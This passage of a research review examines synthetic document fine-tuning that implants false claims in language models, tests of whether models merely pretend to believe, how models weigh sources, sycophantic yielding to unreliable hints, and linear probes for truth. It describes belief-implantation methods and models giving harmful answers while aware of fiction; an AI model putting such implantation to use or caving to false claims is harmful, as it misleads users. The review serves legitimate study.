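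This persistence is closer to a fault than to usable knowledge, because Claude was right and had good arguments. It doesn't show that the model can distinguish good objections from bad ones.

Longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken the false beliefs either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model that reasons in writing before it answers, and tried several ways of making it reason for longer. They asked for up to 30 steps, told it to imagine thinking for a full working day, and forced it to use a fixed number of tokens. Within a single chain of reasoning, the model switched between accepting and rejecting the claim at most 10% of the time. In one case it wrote that recipes commonly say 350°F but still chose 450°F. However, the chains stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself after that. The leading models of late 2026 can use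 much longer reasoning productively and might reject more of the false claims.

In 2026, Sutradhar and Roger repeated part of the comparison on Qwen3-8B, a smaller Alibaba model, with 25 new claims. A user first asked the model whether it was sure, then told it that authoritative references contradicted the claim. Models fine-tuned on documents about a claim kept it more often than models given the claim only in the prompt, which is consistent with the earlier result.

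### Why variety and plausibility mattered

The variety of the training documents strongly affected how widely models applied an implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different instructions they gave the model that wrote them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well as the others on direct questions, but they were much worse at applying the claim to related matters.

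This fits the earlier finding by Yang and colleagues that a model learned more from text relating facts to one another than from repeated paraphrases. To predict the text of a bakery's insurance form, a recipe and a chemistry textbook, a model has to link the baking temperature to fires, timing and proteins respectively. Similarly, a model should learn more about the Corran lighthouse from documents that mention it in connection with shipping, granite and the harbour's debts than from the same number of short biographies of Ada Lindqvist.

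Plausibility affected how well a claim held up. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the false answers in a multiple-choice test. Across the 24 claims, this figure accounted for about 60% of the variation in most measures of success. The model's own rating of how plausible a claim sounded predicted much less. Egregious claims also needed more documents. For one, training for the same number of steps on 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000 lowered the model's rate of agreement with the claim in open questions from 80% to 50%.

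Even when a model learned an egregious claim, it used the claim inconsistently. The model that had learned a false inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as the error when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. It seems too simple to say either that this model believes in inverse cube gravity or that it doesn't.

One possible reason is that a claim about gravity touches so many others. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, by Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), offers a way to put this precisely. It separates how strongly a model supports a claim from how well that support survives alongside the other things the model accepts. A model might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway. If it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Oslo is more fragile. The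 measure is

γ(P) = share of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t

where P is the belief, t is the lowest probability at which the model still counts as believing something, and x ranges over every other statement in the test set that the model doesn't reject. A belief that stays above t whatever is added scores 1.

Dies and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the internal states of 12 models with 3 to 72 billion weights. A belief's own probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. They then compared beliefs of equal probability while a user repeatedly challenged the model, and the less stable ones changed more on average in 83% of the combinations of model and subject. Beliefs about where cities are were more stable than beliefs about medicines or the meanings of words.

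If this holds for implanted claims, it would explain why training could make a model confident in an inverse cube law of gravity without making that belief secure. Much of what the model has learned about orbits and tides counts against such a law, while very little of it bears on what one golfer decided in 2022. But Dies and colleagues studied only beliefs the models already had, so nobody has yet shown that their measure predicts which implanted claims will fail. Many of their statement pairs are also unrelated, such as facts about two different cities, and in those cases a drop in probability may show only that extra text disturbs the model.

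### Whether the model is playing along

A model could pass many of these tests by acting as if the claim were true. The Alignment Forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* compares the original Llama 3.3 70B with a version fine-tuned on 10,000 documents containing a false claim about honey going bad. The fine-tuned model scored between about 48% and 78% on the four main measures of belief from Wang and colleagues, up from almost zero before training. The original model, when told to pretend to believe the claim, scored 100% on all four, and close to that when two challenges from Wang and colleagues were added.

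Slocum and colleagues got a different result from their own version of this test. A model told to pretend did well on direct questions, but when it was also told to scrutinise its reasoning, it usually gave up the claim, while the fine-tuned models did not. The results may differ because the two experiments worded their instructions differently. In both, the pretending model had to reconcile two instructions, and the outcome depended on which one it prioritised. A fine-tuned model has no instruction to pretend, so the fact that it keeps the claim is some evidence against role play, but it could also have learned a role that no instruction switches off.

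Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that supported a false claim, each preceded by a notice that the claim was false and that the model must pretend otherwise. When they removed the notice, the model no longer gave the false answers. Training had taught it to pretend when told to, without changing its ordinary answers. Models trained on the usual documents did change their ordinary answers, so they had learned something different from this kind of pretence.

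The forum post describes a test designed so that a pretending model would fail it. The experiment implanted the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, then checked whether the model would let a user drink it. A model that was only playing along should stop when someone might get hurt. The result wasn't as clear as the author had hoped, and a commenter pointed out that the model seemed not to have learned the claim very well. The author also found that DeepSeek's R1 model would produce harmful answers while noting in its reasoning that the situation was fictional, so willingness to do harm doesn't prove belief.

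Sutradhar and Roger show another way that behaviour can mislead. They fine-tuned one model on documents about many false claims, each document preceded by its claim in a labelled slot. They then put a new claim in the slot and asked the model about it. A model without this training that went along with such a claim almost always said that it came from the prompt. After training on 10,000 other claims, the model asserted the new one as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9%. Further training that rewarded the model for never mentioning the slot made it sound even more convinced. They acknowledge that this reward could have changed what the model mentions without changing what it believes.

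*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that none of these problems is unique to implanted claims. Checking whether a model gained a belief through fine-tuning takes the same methods as checking whether it had one beforehand. Whether a belief varies with context probably depends more on its content than on how the model acquired it. If so, the doubts about the baking temperature apply equally to much of what models learned in pretraining. Behaviour can still rule out the simplest account, that a model has only learned to repeat sentences. Slocum and colleagues add evidence that the most plausible implanted claims look much like genuine knowledge in a model's internal states.

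### Firmly held falsehoods and knowledge

Fine-tuning on documents can thus produce something that works like a belief, but that doesn't show that it produces knowledge. Every claim in the main experiments was false, and nobody can know something false. The more serious worry is that the method would probably implant a true claim no more firmly than an equally plausible false one.

A child whose teacher gives her one wrong date in a year of history lessons may believe it as firmly as the right ones, but she still knows the right ones. So showing that a method can implant falsehoods doesn't show that it never gives knowledge. It matters more whether the learner would have noticed clear signs that something was wrong.

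Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed which parts were untrue. Belief in the egregious claims fell, but belief in the more plausible ones hardly changed. When shown such a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the models easily recognised that it wasn't. So they could spot the defeater, but training either didn't engage that ability or instilled the beliefs despite it. Changing the apparent credibility of the people quoted in the documents made little difference.

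For plausible claims, then, the models were much like Lackey's infatuated Quinn. They were a little more discerning about implausible claims, which they held less firmly, as Hume would have advised. They may not have been weighing evidence, since a new answer that competes with a well-learned old one would be held less firmly anyway. This competition gives true claims some advantage, but only where the model has already learned enough truth to resist the false ones.

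Training on invented material may also weaken that resistance. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and a made-up river called the Ondari. Models trained on documents about a single false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, although their scores on three general tests of ability stayed about the same. A person who learned one false fact wouldn't normally become less sure that Hogwarts is fictional.

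Developers also use the method for purposes other than implanting false claims. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on synthetic documents that reflect the principles in Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave.

### How far written-to-order documents resemble testimony

The documents in these experiments probably make a claim easier to implant than human testimony would. They all start from one description of the world, so they agree with one another. When Slocum and colleagues improved a set of poor documents in different ways, making them more consistent and more direct about the claim helped a great deal, while making them more realistic helped much less. Sutradhar and Roger had a model go through every document to remove hedging and any allusion to the truth. People writing about a disputed lighthouse do hedge, and they often mention the rival architect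 to dismiss him.

The documents are also less varied than their number suggests. At one point Højmark and Scheurer found that the name "Sarah Chen" occurred 439,000 times in their synthetic data. They gave the writing model a list of things to avoid and a supply of random names to prevent this, but less obvious patterns are harder to find and remove. The documents used by Slocum and colleagues contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. As a result, a trained model often named the implanted claim when asked whether it had any surprising beliefs. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe how hard it is to make documents about fictional events realistic.

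Researchers can imitate some of the indirectness of human writing. Sutradhar and Roger had a model write documents in six styles, some stating the claim outright and others taking it for granted or mentioning it in passing. But because the model is given the claim in its prompt, the claim still shapes what it writes. A harbour clerk who records a payment to Lindqvist for "the lantern room" isn't trying to tell anyone who designed the lighthouse, so a reader has to infer that from the record.

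The number of documents also differs. Implanted claims usually took hold somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, while a local archive might mention Lindqvist a dozen times. A true fact about an obscure building contradicts less of what a model has already learned than a false one about cakes, so it may need far fewer documents. Independent writers would also make connections that a single model wouldn't, and that kind of variety helped implanted claims to spread. A modest collection of human documents might therefore teach a fact better than its size suggests, if the writers agreed. The experiments provide much less evidence about what happens when writers disagree, because each model was fine-tuned on documents that supported only one side.

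## Experiments on whether a model weighs who is speaking

Suppose the harbour archive credits Ada Lindqvist with the Corran lighthouse, while an anonymous hoaxer credits Erik Holm. A careful reader would give the archive more weight. A language model could do so either during training or afterwards. During training, the archive's documents might have more effect than the hoaxer's on what the model later treats as true. After training, a user might paste both claims into a prompt, and the model might prefer the one from the better source. A model could do either without the other, but what happens during training matters more to whether a model can acquire knowledge through fine-tuning.

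### Learning in training which source to rely on

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found that a model can learn to absorb claims from one source more readily than from another. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, in two stages.

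The first stage contained short definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", meaning that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. The opening string was one of two random labels, each standing for a source. Separate documents contained questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions labelled "qwerty" were always right, so the answers about "xyz" fitted Cleopatra. Definitions with the other label were always wrong, so if one equated "abc" with Socrates, none of the answers about "abc" fitted Socrates.

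The second stage contained new definitions under both labels, all correct, and no questions. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the labels differently, and its loss on the two kinds of definition was nearly the same. Yet it answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable label. The difference was small but persisted across 20 runs. A model can therefore learn two statements equally well, as measured by the loss, but make more use of the one from the more reliable source.

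Ordinary training text could teach a similar habit. An encyclopedia article helps a model predict more of what other people write than a hoaxer's post does, just as a definition from the reliable source helped the model predict other documents in the first stage of the experiment. The effect in the experiment grew as the labels indicated more accurately which definitions were right. It first became noticeable in models with a billion weights and was stronger in larger ones.

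When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind an alias, the gap between the two labels widened, but definitions under a label the model had never seen did better than those under the reliable one. They could not explain this. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable label more than to favor the reliable one, but that wouldn't explain why an unfamiliar label did better than one that had always been accurate. When they merged the two stages, definitions under the reliable label did best. On the direct question, the effect disappeared when the alias came after the person's name, which resembles the reversal curse.

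The model also learned to favour what was useful for prediction, which is not always what is true. If thousands of websites copied the hoaxer's story about Holm, his posts would help a model predict a lot of text, and a model that learned in this way might come to treat him as a good source.

### Credible names in the training documents

Slocum and colleagues looked for the same kind of source sensitivity in synthetic document fine-tuning and mostly did not find it. They had Claude revise their finished documents in four ways, changing as little else as possible. One version attributed the false claim to real, well-known people and institutions, and another to believable invented ones. A third removed every affiliation and sign of credibility. The fourth replaced technical terms with everyday language.

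The first three versions implanted the claims about equally well. Rewriting the documents in everyday language weakened belief on some tests, especially one that gave the model highly technical text. But this revision changed more of the wording and often made the documents more generic, so the drop may have had little to do with authority.

The two experiments differ in how the model could know that a source was reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their labels a track record, which the model saw during the same fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues relied on whatever Llama 3.3 70B had learned about universities and newspapers in pretraining. If pretraining reliably taught models to learn more from respected institutions, naming those institutions should have helped.

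They might have helped in a way the test could not detect. Slocum and colleagues usually trained on at least four times as many documents as the model typically needed to learn a claim. A small advantage per document could disappear once the model had learned the claim about as well as it was going to. A fairer test would use only enough documents for the model to begin believing the claim.

The documents also agreed with one another, and a source's reputation matters most when sources disagree. If every source credits Lindqvist, a reader has little reason to compare their trustworthiness. Neither experiment trained a model on two sources that answered the same question differently and then swapped the attributions. The negative result is therefore evidence against a strong, automatic preference for prestigious names, but it doesn't show whether a model can learn to favour a source whose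 record it has seen.

### Whose words the model learns to produce

The effect of training text also depends on whether the model learns it as its own speech or as someone else's. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that people's core beliefs about themselves shape how they react to events. The study used six such beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each.

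For each belief, they fine-tuned ten models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights, on about 340 brief first-person reactions to everyday situations. They then tested each model on kinds of response that were not in the fine-tuning data, such as saying how it would cope with an event or why the event happened. Each test item offered six replies, one for each belief, and they took the reply with the highest average probability per token as the model's answer.

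Before training, the models chose a given belief on 16.7% of these items on average, the rate expected by chance. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often. Training on neutral replies to the same situations did not produce this shift.

GPT-4o wrote the training sentences. The situations came from clinical cases that a psychiatrist recalled, and clinicians wrote the test, but the reactions were not real patients' words. The experiment is therefore evidence about learning from a speaker's manner, and only indirectly about learning from human testimony.

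Wu and colleagues also presented the same sentences in four ways. The table gives the average shift toward the trained belief, in percentage points.

| How the sentences appeared in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Another person's thoughts ("Sam thought…") | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
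| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Differences in how well the models learned the four versions don't explain how far the belief spread. In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss fell by similar amounts in all four, and Qwen3-8B learned the worksheet best even though the belief spread least from it. Grammatical person doesn't explain the order either, because the thought record was in the first person and had less effect than the report about Sam. Wu and colleagues conclude that producing the sentences as replies was what mattered. But the formats also differed in other ways, and more than half of the effect remained even with the worksheet.

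The trained beliefs affected whether models stated what they knew. Wu and colleagues compared models trained to sound incapable with models trained to sound capable. They used factual questions that both groups answered correctly when they had to choose an answer. When "I don't know" was also an option, the models trained to sound incapable chose it about three to six times as often as the others.

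When Wu and colleagues subtracted the probability Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each reply after the neutral prompt "Say something", the shift fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Much of the effect was therefore a general tendency to produce certain sentences whatever the prompt, so the results do not establish that the models had formed settled opinions of themselves.

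None of the four formats was more reliable than the others, so the experiment doesn't test source sensitivity. But it suggests a problem for anyone who wants a model to weigh testimony. A developer can teach the Lindqvist claim as a document in which a harbourmaster makes it, or as an answer in the model's own voice. If facts behave like these beliefs, which the experiment did not test, the answer would have more effect, but the model would no longer have the harbourmaster to assess as a source.

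### Misjudging a source and ignoring one's own judgement

A model that weighs sources well in a prompt may not have weighed them during training. Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents labelled as false. The models could recognise such a document as untrustworthy when shown it, but they had still absorbed the more plausible claims. Tests with prompts show whether a model can weigh sources, an ability it would need in order to weigh them while learning.

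In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on questions with numerical answers, such as Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984. After a model answered, they told it that a named news outlet had given a figure and asked what its answer was now. The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 outlets varied in popularity and in reliability, as measured by a composite of existing ratings.

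If models weighed their sources, they would change their answers more for reliable outlets. The correlation between the size of the change and the outlet's reliability was between 0.02 and 0.06, on a scale where 0 means reliability had no effect and 1 means the models followed it perfectly. When two outlets made the same claim about the same question, the more reliable one changed the model's answer more only 51% or 52% of the time. Popularity had about twice as much influence as reliability, though both effects were tiny.

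A model may mistake the hoaxer's website for a respectable newspaper, or it may identify the website as unreliable and adopt the claim about Holm anyway. To separate these errors, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each outlet before deciding whether to change their answers. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the outlets' actual ratings, so they were partly accurate but often wrong. The size of the change in a model's answer correlated at 0.46 with its own rating of the outlet, so the models also made incomplete use of their ratings.

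The second figure probably overstates the models' ability, because the prompt had just raised the issue of reliability. It also shows that a simple instruction can help. Larger and newer models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing between sources. This makes sense if rejecting a false number depends mainly on knowing the subject, while weighing an outlet requires recalling facts about it and applying them to a different subject.

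The design made reputation less useful than it normally is, because reliable outlets were just as likely as unreliable ones to give a figure three times too high. A model that was confident of the answer had good reason to ignore both. But the models weren't told that the researchers had assigned claims without regard to quality, and on the many questions where they were unsure, they should have shifted their answers further toward a figure from a reliable outlet than toward the same figure from an unreliable one.

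### One dubious document, or two that disagree

Models do better when a reliable source and an unreliable one contradict each other. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) had GPT-4o write about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of publications ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to a fan-fiction website. They gave each document a web address and told models in the prompt to ignore untrustworthy sources.

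In one task, the only document with the answer was unreliable, so the model should have declined to answer. In another, a reliable document gave a slightly different figure, which the model should have preferred. A third task asked for a factual summary based on both kinds of source. The table shows how often models failed when the unreliable document was fan fiction and any reliable document was in the style of *Britannica*.

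| Model | Answered from fan fiction alone | Failed to give *Britannica*'s figure | Let the fan fiction influence a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose the encyclopedia over the story when they disagreed, so it could tell them apart. But when it had only the story, it almost always repeated the story's figure, despite the instruction.

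Ahdritz and Kleiman found that all the models could identify the better sources when asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that Reuters was more trustworthy than another source, but still declined to choose between their accounts of the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. In another case, its reasoning began with a warning not to rely on the fan fiction but gradually stopped taking the warning into account, and it named a grant programme that appeared only in the story.

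Models that reasoned in writing did better overall, probably because they could refer to their own assessment of a source. The models are now old, and a real search returns far more than two documents. The invented subjects may also have affected the results, because models sometimes suspected that the exercise was fictional. But that suspicion should have made them more likely to decline, so it can't explain why they trusted the fan fiction.

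### How much a stated track record should count

A source's web address tells a model only roughly how reliable it is. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, stated the reliability as a number. They gave small models four-option questions with a hint that someone thought the answer was a particular option. Suppose the hint-giver is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. The hint-giver will name the suggested option with probability r if it is correct and (1 − r)/3 if it is not. Bayes' rule then implies that the hint should change the option's log-odds by

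log(3r / (1 − r))

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the option is right and the probability that it is wrong. At r = 25%, the hint-giver is no better than chance, so the change in log-odds should be zero. Below 25%, the hint counts against the option.

Guo and colleagues raised the hint-giver's stated accuracy from 5% to 95%, which should have increased the log-odds of the suggested answer by 5.89. The increase was only 1.46 for Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.40 for Gemma 4 E2B. Both models also moved toward the suggested answer when the hint-giver's stated accuracy was at chance, and even when it was zero.

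Other hints came from a professor, a friend or the user's dog. The professor had the most influence, but the dog had nearly as much as the friend. On average, the dog's opinion raised the log-odds of the suggested option by at least 2, enough to raise a probability of 25% to about 71%. When Guo and colleagues attributed the hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", it still raised the two models' log-odds for the suggested option by 0.44 on average, enough to raise 25% to about 34%. But the models moved strongly away from an option when a professor said that it was not the answer, so they could use a hint as evidence against an option.

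Training that rewards a model for following hints could produce this behaviour. In a toy experiment, Guo and colleagues rewarded a small network equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one. The network learned to follow both, although it still followed the informative source more. Nobody has shown that Qwen or Gemma learned to follow hints in this way.

These models have 2 to 3 billion weights, and much more capable models do respond to a source's credibility. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on questions they had answered correctly. A false claim changed their answers more often when it came from an expert or a textbook than when it came from the user. It also had more effect as the source's stated accuracy rose from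 20% to 50% to 90%. When the user and a professor backed different wrong answers, the models sided with the professor more often.

This seems to contradict the near-zero scores Ashkinaze and colleagues found, but the tasks differed. "A professor who teaches this subject" is an obvious sign of credibility, whereas a news outlet's name helps only if the model recalls the outlet's record. Also, Ashkinaze and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5, so newer models may have improved.

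Even the strong models may be adjusting their overall level of trust more than their trust in each source. In a further test, half the suggestions were correct and half were wrong. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a trustworthy source's 98% of the time. For Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. Opus 5 resisted unsupported claims much better, but it also turned down most of the good advice.

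Shapira and colleagues found a possible reason in two smaller models. When they set to zero 1,000 weights that supported giving in to users, the models also became less willing to accept corrections from experts. If gullibility and openness to good testimony depend on some of the same weights, reducing one without the other will be difficult.

### What a track record is evidence of

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a 20-week record of river forecasts by two people in an invented village. One had been right 18 times and the other 10. All six models gave more weight to the better forecaster's new forecasts.

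Guan then asked the models to rate explanations of local events, such as whether a summer fever came from goat pens or from burial-ground spirits. Five of the six rated a natural explanation 18 to 30 points higher, on a 100-point scale, when the better forecaster endorsed it instead of the worse one. For spiritual explanations, the difference was at most 6 points. The sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave ratings that barely depended on the forecaster's record for either kind of explanation.

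One explanation is that the models considered spirits so unlikely that nobody's testimony could make the spiritual claims believable. To test this, Guan told them to answer as lifelong residents of a village where spirits exist, which made those claims much more plausible to them. The gap then closed in Qwen3.5-27B but persisted in the other four models. Those four seem to have treated skill at river forecasting as evidence of competence in natural matters only. That is partly reasonable, but such skill is also weak evidence of knowing what causes fevers.

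The forecaster's account of his method mattered too. The models gave his record less weight on natural questions if he said a river spirit told him the levels than if he said he read a measuring post. Similarly, a good reader would think less of an archivist who had been right about every building in Corran but claimed to get the answers from a ghost.

### What the theories of testimony require, and what people do

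Local reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to trust a particular speaker. The strongest models partly meet this requirement, since they follow experts more than unqualified speakers and respond to how accurate a speaker is said to be. The small models that followed a dog don't meet it, and neither does a model that repeats fan fiction when nothing better is available.

Non-reductionists require less of hearers, who may believe a speaker by default unless they have a defeater. Several of the tests supplied one by describing the speaker as malicious or warning the model to ignore untrustworthy websites, and some models failed even this more lenient standard. The failure is strange by human standards because the models could often identify the unreliable source. Philosophers who require hearers to watch for defeaters usually assume that a hearer who notices one will act on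 it.

There is less evidence about learning by fine-tuning, and it is more mixed. Pythia learned to take up more from one source than from another, so training does not have to make a model accept every document equally. In this respect Pythia differs from Lackey's infatuated Quinn, who believes Kevin whatever the evidence. But the experiment by Slocum and colleagues suggests that established reputations may have little effect in practice, at least when thousands of documents agree.

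People are better than this in some ways, even as young children. In experiments that Guan reviews, preschoolers preferred to learn new words from speakers who had named familiar objects correctly, and four-year-olds kept track of which speakers were more accurate. Children also gave less credit to speakers who had been accurate only with help. The six models did something similar with the river forecasts, but they were given the full record, whereas a child has to remember who was right.

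In a study across 24 countries that Guan used for comparison, adults rated meaningless New-Age statements as more credible when the supposed author was a physicist rather than a spiritual leader (4.34 versus 3.69 on a seven-point scale). Most of the models favored the spiritual leader, and switched to the physicist only when Guan rewrote the statements as equally meaningless ones in the vocabulary of physics. Neither the people nor the models were detecting that the statements were meaningless.

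Ashkinaze and colleagues found that most of the 299 American users they surveyed agreed that a model should change its answer more for a reliable source. People don't always meet that standard. The same paper cites research in which searching online to check false claims made people more likely to believe them. If knowledge from testimony required consistently good judgement of sources, many people would know much less than they seem to. Ordinary human knowledge fits better with a weaker requirement, that a hearer would usually notice clear signs of unreliability and respond to them. The strongest models come closer to meeting this weaker requirement when they read a prompt than any model in these experiments has been shown to when it learns from documents.

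## Measurements of what a model represents as true

A model can recognise that a document is untrustworthy and still absorb its claims, so neither its judgements nor its answers fully reveal what it accepts. Researchers have therefore studied the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. They usually use linear probes, which can show whether a model processes a fine-tuned claim in the same way as claims it already treats as true, although it is less clear what that similarity means.

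### How a linear probe works

As a model reads a sentence, each layer produces a vector of activations for every token, usually thousands of numbers long. Researchers give the model statements whose truth is settled, about half of them false. For each statement they save the vector at one layer, usually for the last token, because that vector can draw on the whole sentence. If h is the saved vector, the probe computes

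p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a single number. A program adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The language model's weights stay fixed, and the probe receives only h, not the words of the statement.

Suppose that h had just two numbers and that fitting the probe on statements about cities gave w = (2, −1) and b = −1. With invented activations, the results might look like this:

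| Statement | h | w · h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Oslo is in Norway | (3, 0) | 5 | 0.99 |
| Paris is in Norway | (−1, 1) | −4 | 0.02 |
| Oslo is in France | (0, 2) | −3 | 0.05 |
| Lindqvist designed the Corran lighthouse, before fine-tuning | (0.5, 1) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Lindqvist designed the Corran lighthouse, after fine-tuning | (1.5, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |

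The probe classifies the four city statements correctly, but it might have learned something that holds only for cities, so researchers test probes on other subjects, such as animals or chemical elements. If this probe passed those tests, the last two rows would be evidence that fine-tuning had changed how the model represents the claim about Ada Lindqvist. Fine-tuning can also shift activations in general, so fitting a new probe to the fine-tuned model, using statements unrelated to lighthouses, is safer.

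### What else a probe might detect

Several early results suggested that models represent truth internally. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues fitted a probe without using labels for which statements were true. They paired each statement with its negation and looked for a direction in the activations along which the probabilities of the two added up to one. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network on labelled statements. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used a simpler method, taking the direction between the average activation for true statements and the average for false ones.

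In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested how well such probes work on negated statements. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe for a Meta model with 33 billion weights and trained it on several subjects. They then tested it on a subject it had not seen and on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy across three layers.

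| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements, with no negated statements in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after training on the ordinary versions and on negated statements about the other subject | 53–60% | 57–63% |

About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored around 50%. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18% on the scientific facts, because it would have misclassified the negation of every statement it had classified correctly. The actual scores were between these two figures, which suggests that the probe had learned a feature that correlated with truth in ordinary statements and only partly responded to negation.

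More negated sentences in training would probably help, but other confusions are harder to remove. Researchers need settled facts to label their statements, and such facts are also, for example, easy to verify online and believed by most people in the West. A probe could learn any of these properties instead of truth and score just as well.

Burns and colleagues' method needs no labels, but many properties besides truth meet its requirement that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. If most people in Corran would say that Lindqvist designed the lighthouse, they would also reject the statement that she didn't, so a probe for local opinion would meet the requirement too. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023. After fine-tuning on documents that all credit Lindqvist, a high probability from the probe could likewise reflect only the documents'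 agreement.

### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed a stricter standard in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. An internal state should meet four conditions to count as belief-like, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

They also answer sceptics who think that a system trained to predict text can't have beliefs. They argue that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected people for reproducing, not for believing truths, but people still track the truth in many areas because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. A language model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

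Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right on questions where the model should have learned the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein include this requirement because they want beliefs to help explain why models perform well, and mostly false beliefs would not explain this.

Coherence requires the state to be consistent with logic and meaning. A probe that gives a high probability to "Lindqvist designed the lighthouse" should give a low one to "Lindqvist did not design the lighthouse" and a high one to "The lighthouse's designer was Lindqvist". The last comparison is worth checking in any fine-tuned model because of the reversal curse.

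Uniformity requires the same method of reading the state to work across subjects. Without it, a probe fitted on statements about cities would not work on statements about lighthouses. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for the researcher's convenience, since a model could track truth differently for each subject. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity.

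Use requires the state to affect what the model does, as a belief would. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. A researcher could alter the model's activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that state. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler test: they changed the activations that seemed to encode truth and checked whether the model became worse at labelling statements true or false.

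*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) later applied all four conditions and found better support for some than for others. It reports strong accuracy in large models but only moderate coherence. Altering activations along the probe's direction reliably changed the models' behavior. Training the probes on varied data gave directions that were consistent across subjects, which partly addresses the worry about uniformity.

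Dies and colleagues got a more favourable result on one kind of coherence. They measured the probability of a claim, of a second claim, and of the first given the second, then calculated how much these probabilities would have to change to be consistent with each other. The median change was between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject. Some of this consistency may come from the method, because they trained the probe for conditional statements on labels that already followed a logical rule.

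### Claims a model has no information about

In the lighthouse example, the probe gave the Lindqvist claim a probability of 0.27 before fine-tuning. That looks like mild disbelief, although the lighthouse had not appeared in the model's training data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that a probe needs a third category, besides true and false, for claims where the model has too little support for either the claim or its negation.

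An ordinary probe's output isn't a reliable measure of confidence. A middling score could mean that the model is unsure, or only that the probe fails to detect what the model represents as true. So even if belief is a matter of degree, and 0.27 would be a sensible figure for one architect among many, the score may not measure the model's degree of belief.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to two other common assumptions. Researchers usually label statements by what people know, though the model may have learned something else. They also tend to read the activations at the last token, though the information may be clearest earlier, at the word that completes the claim.

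Their own probe uses every token in a statement to classify it as true, false or neither. They tested it on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion weights, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For statements that are neither true nor false, they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

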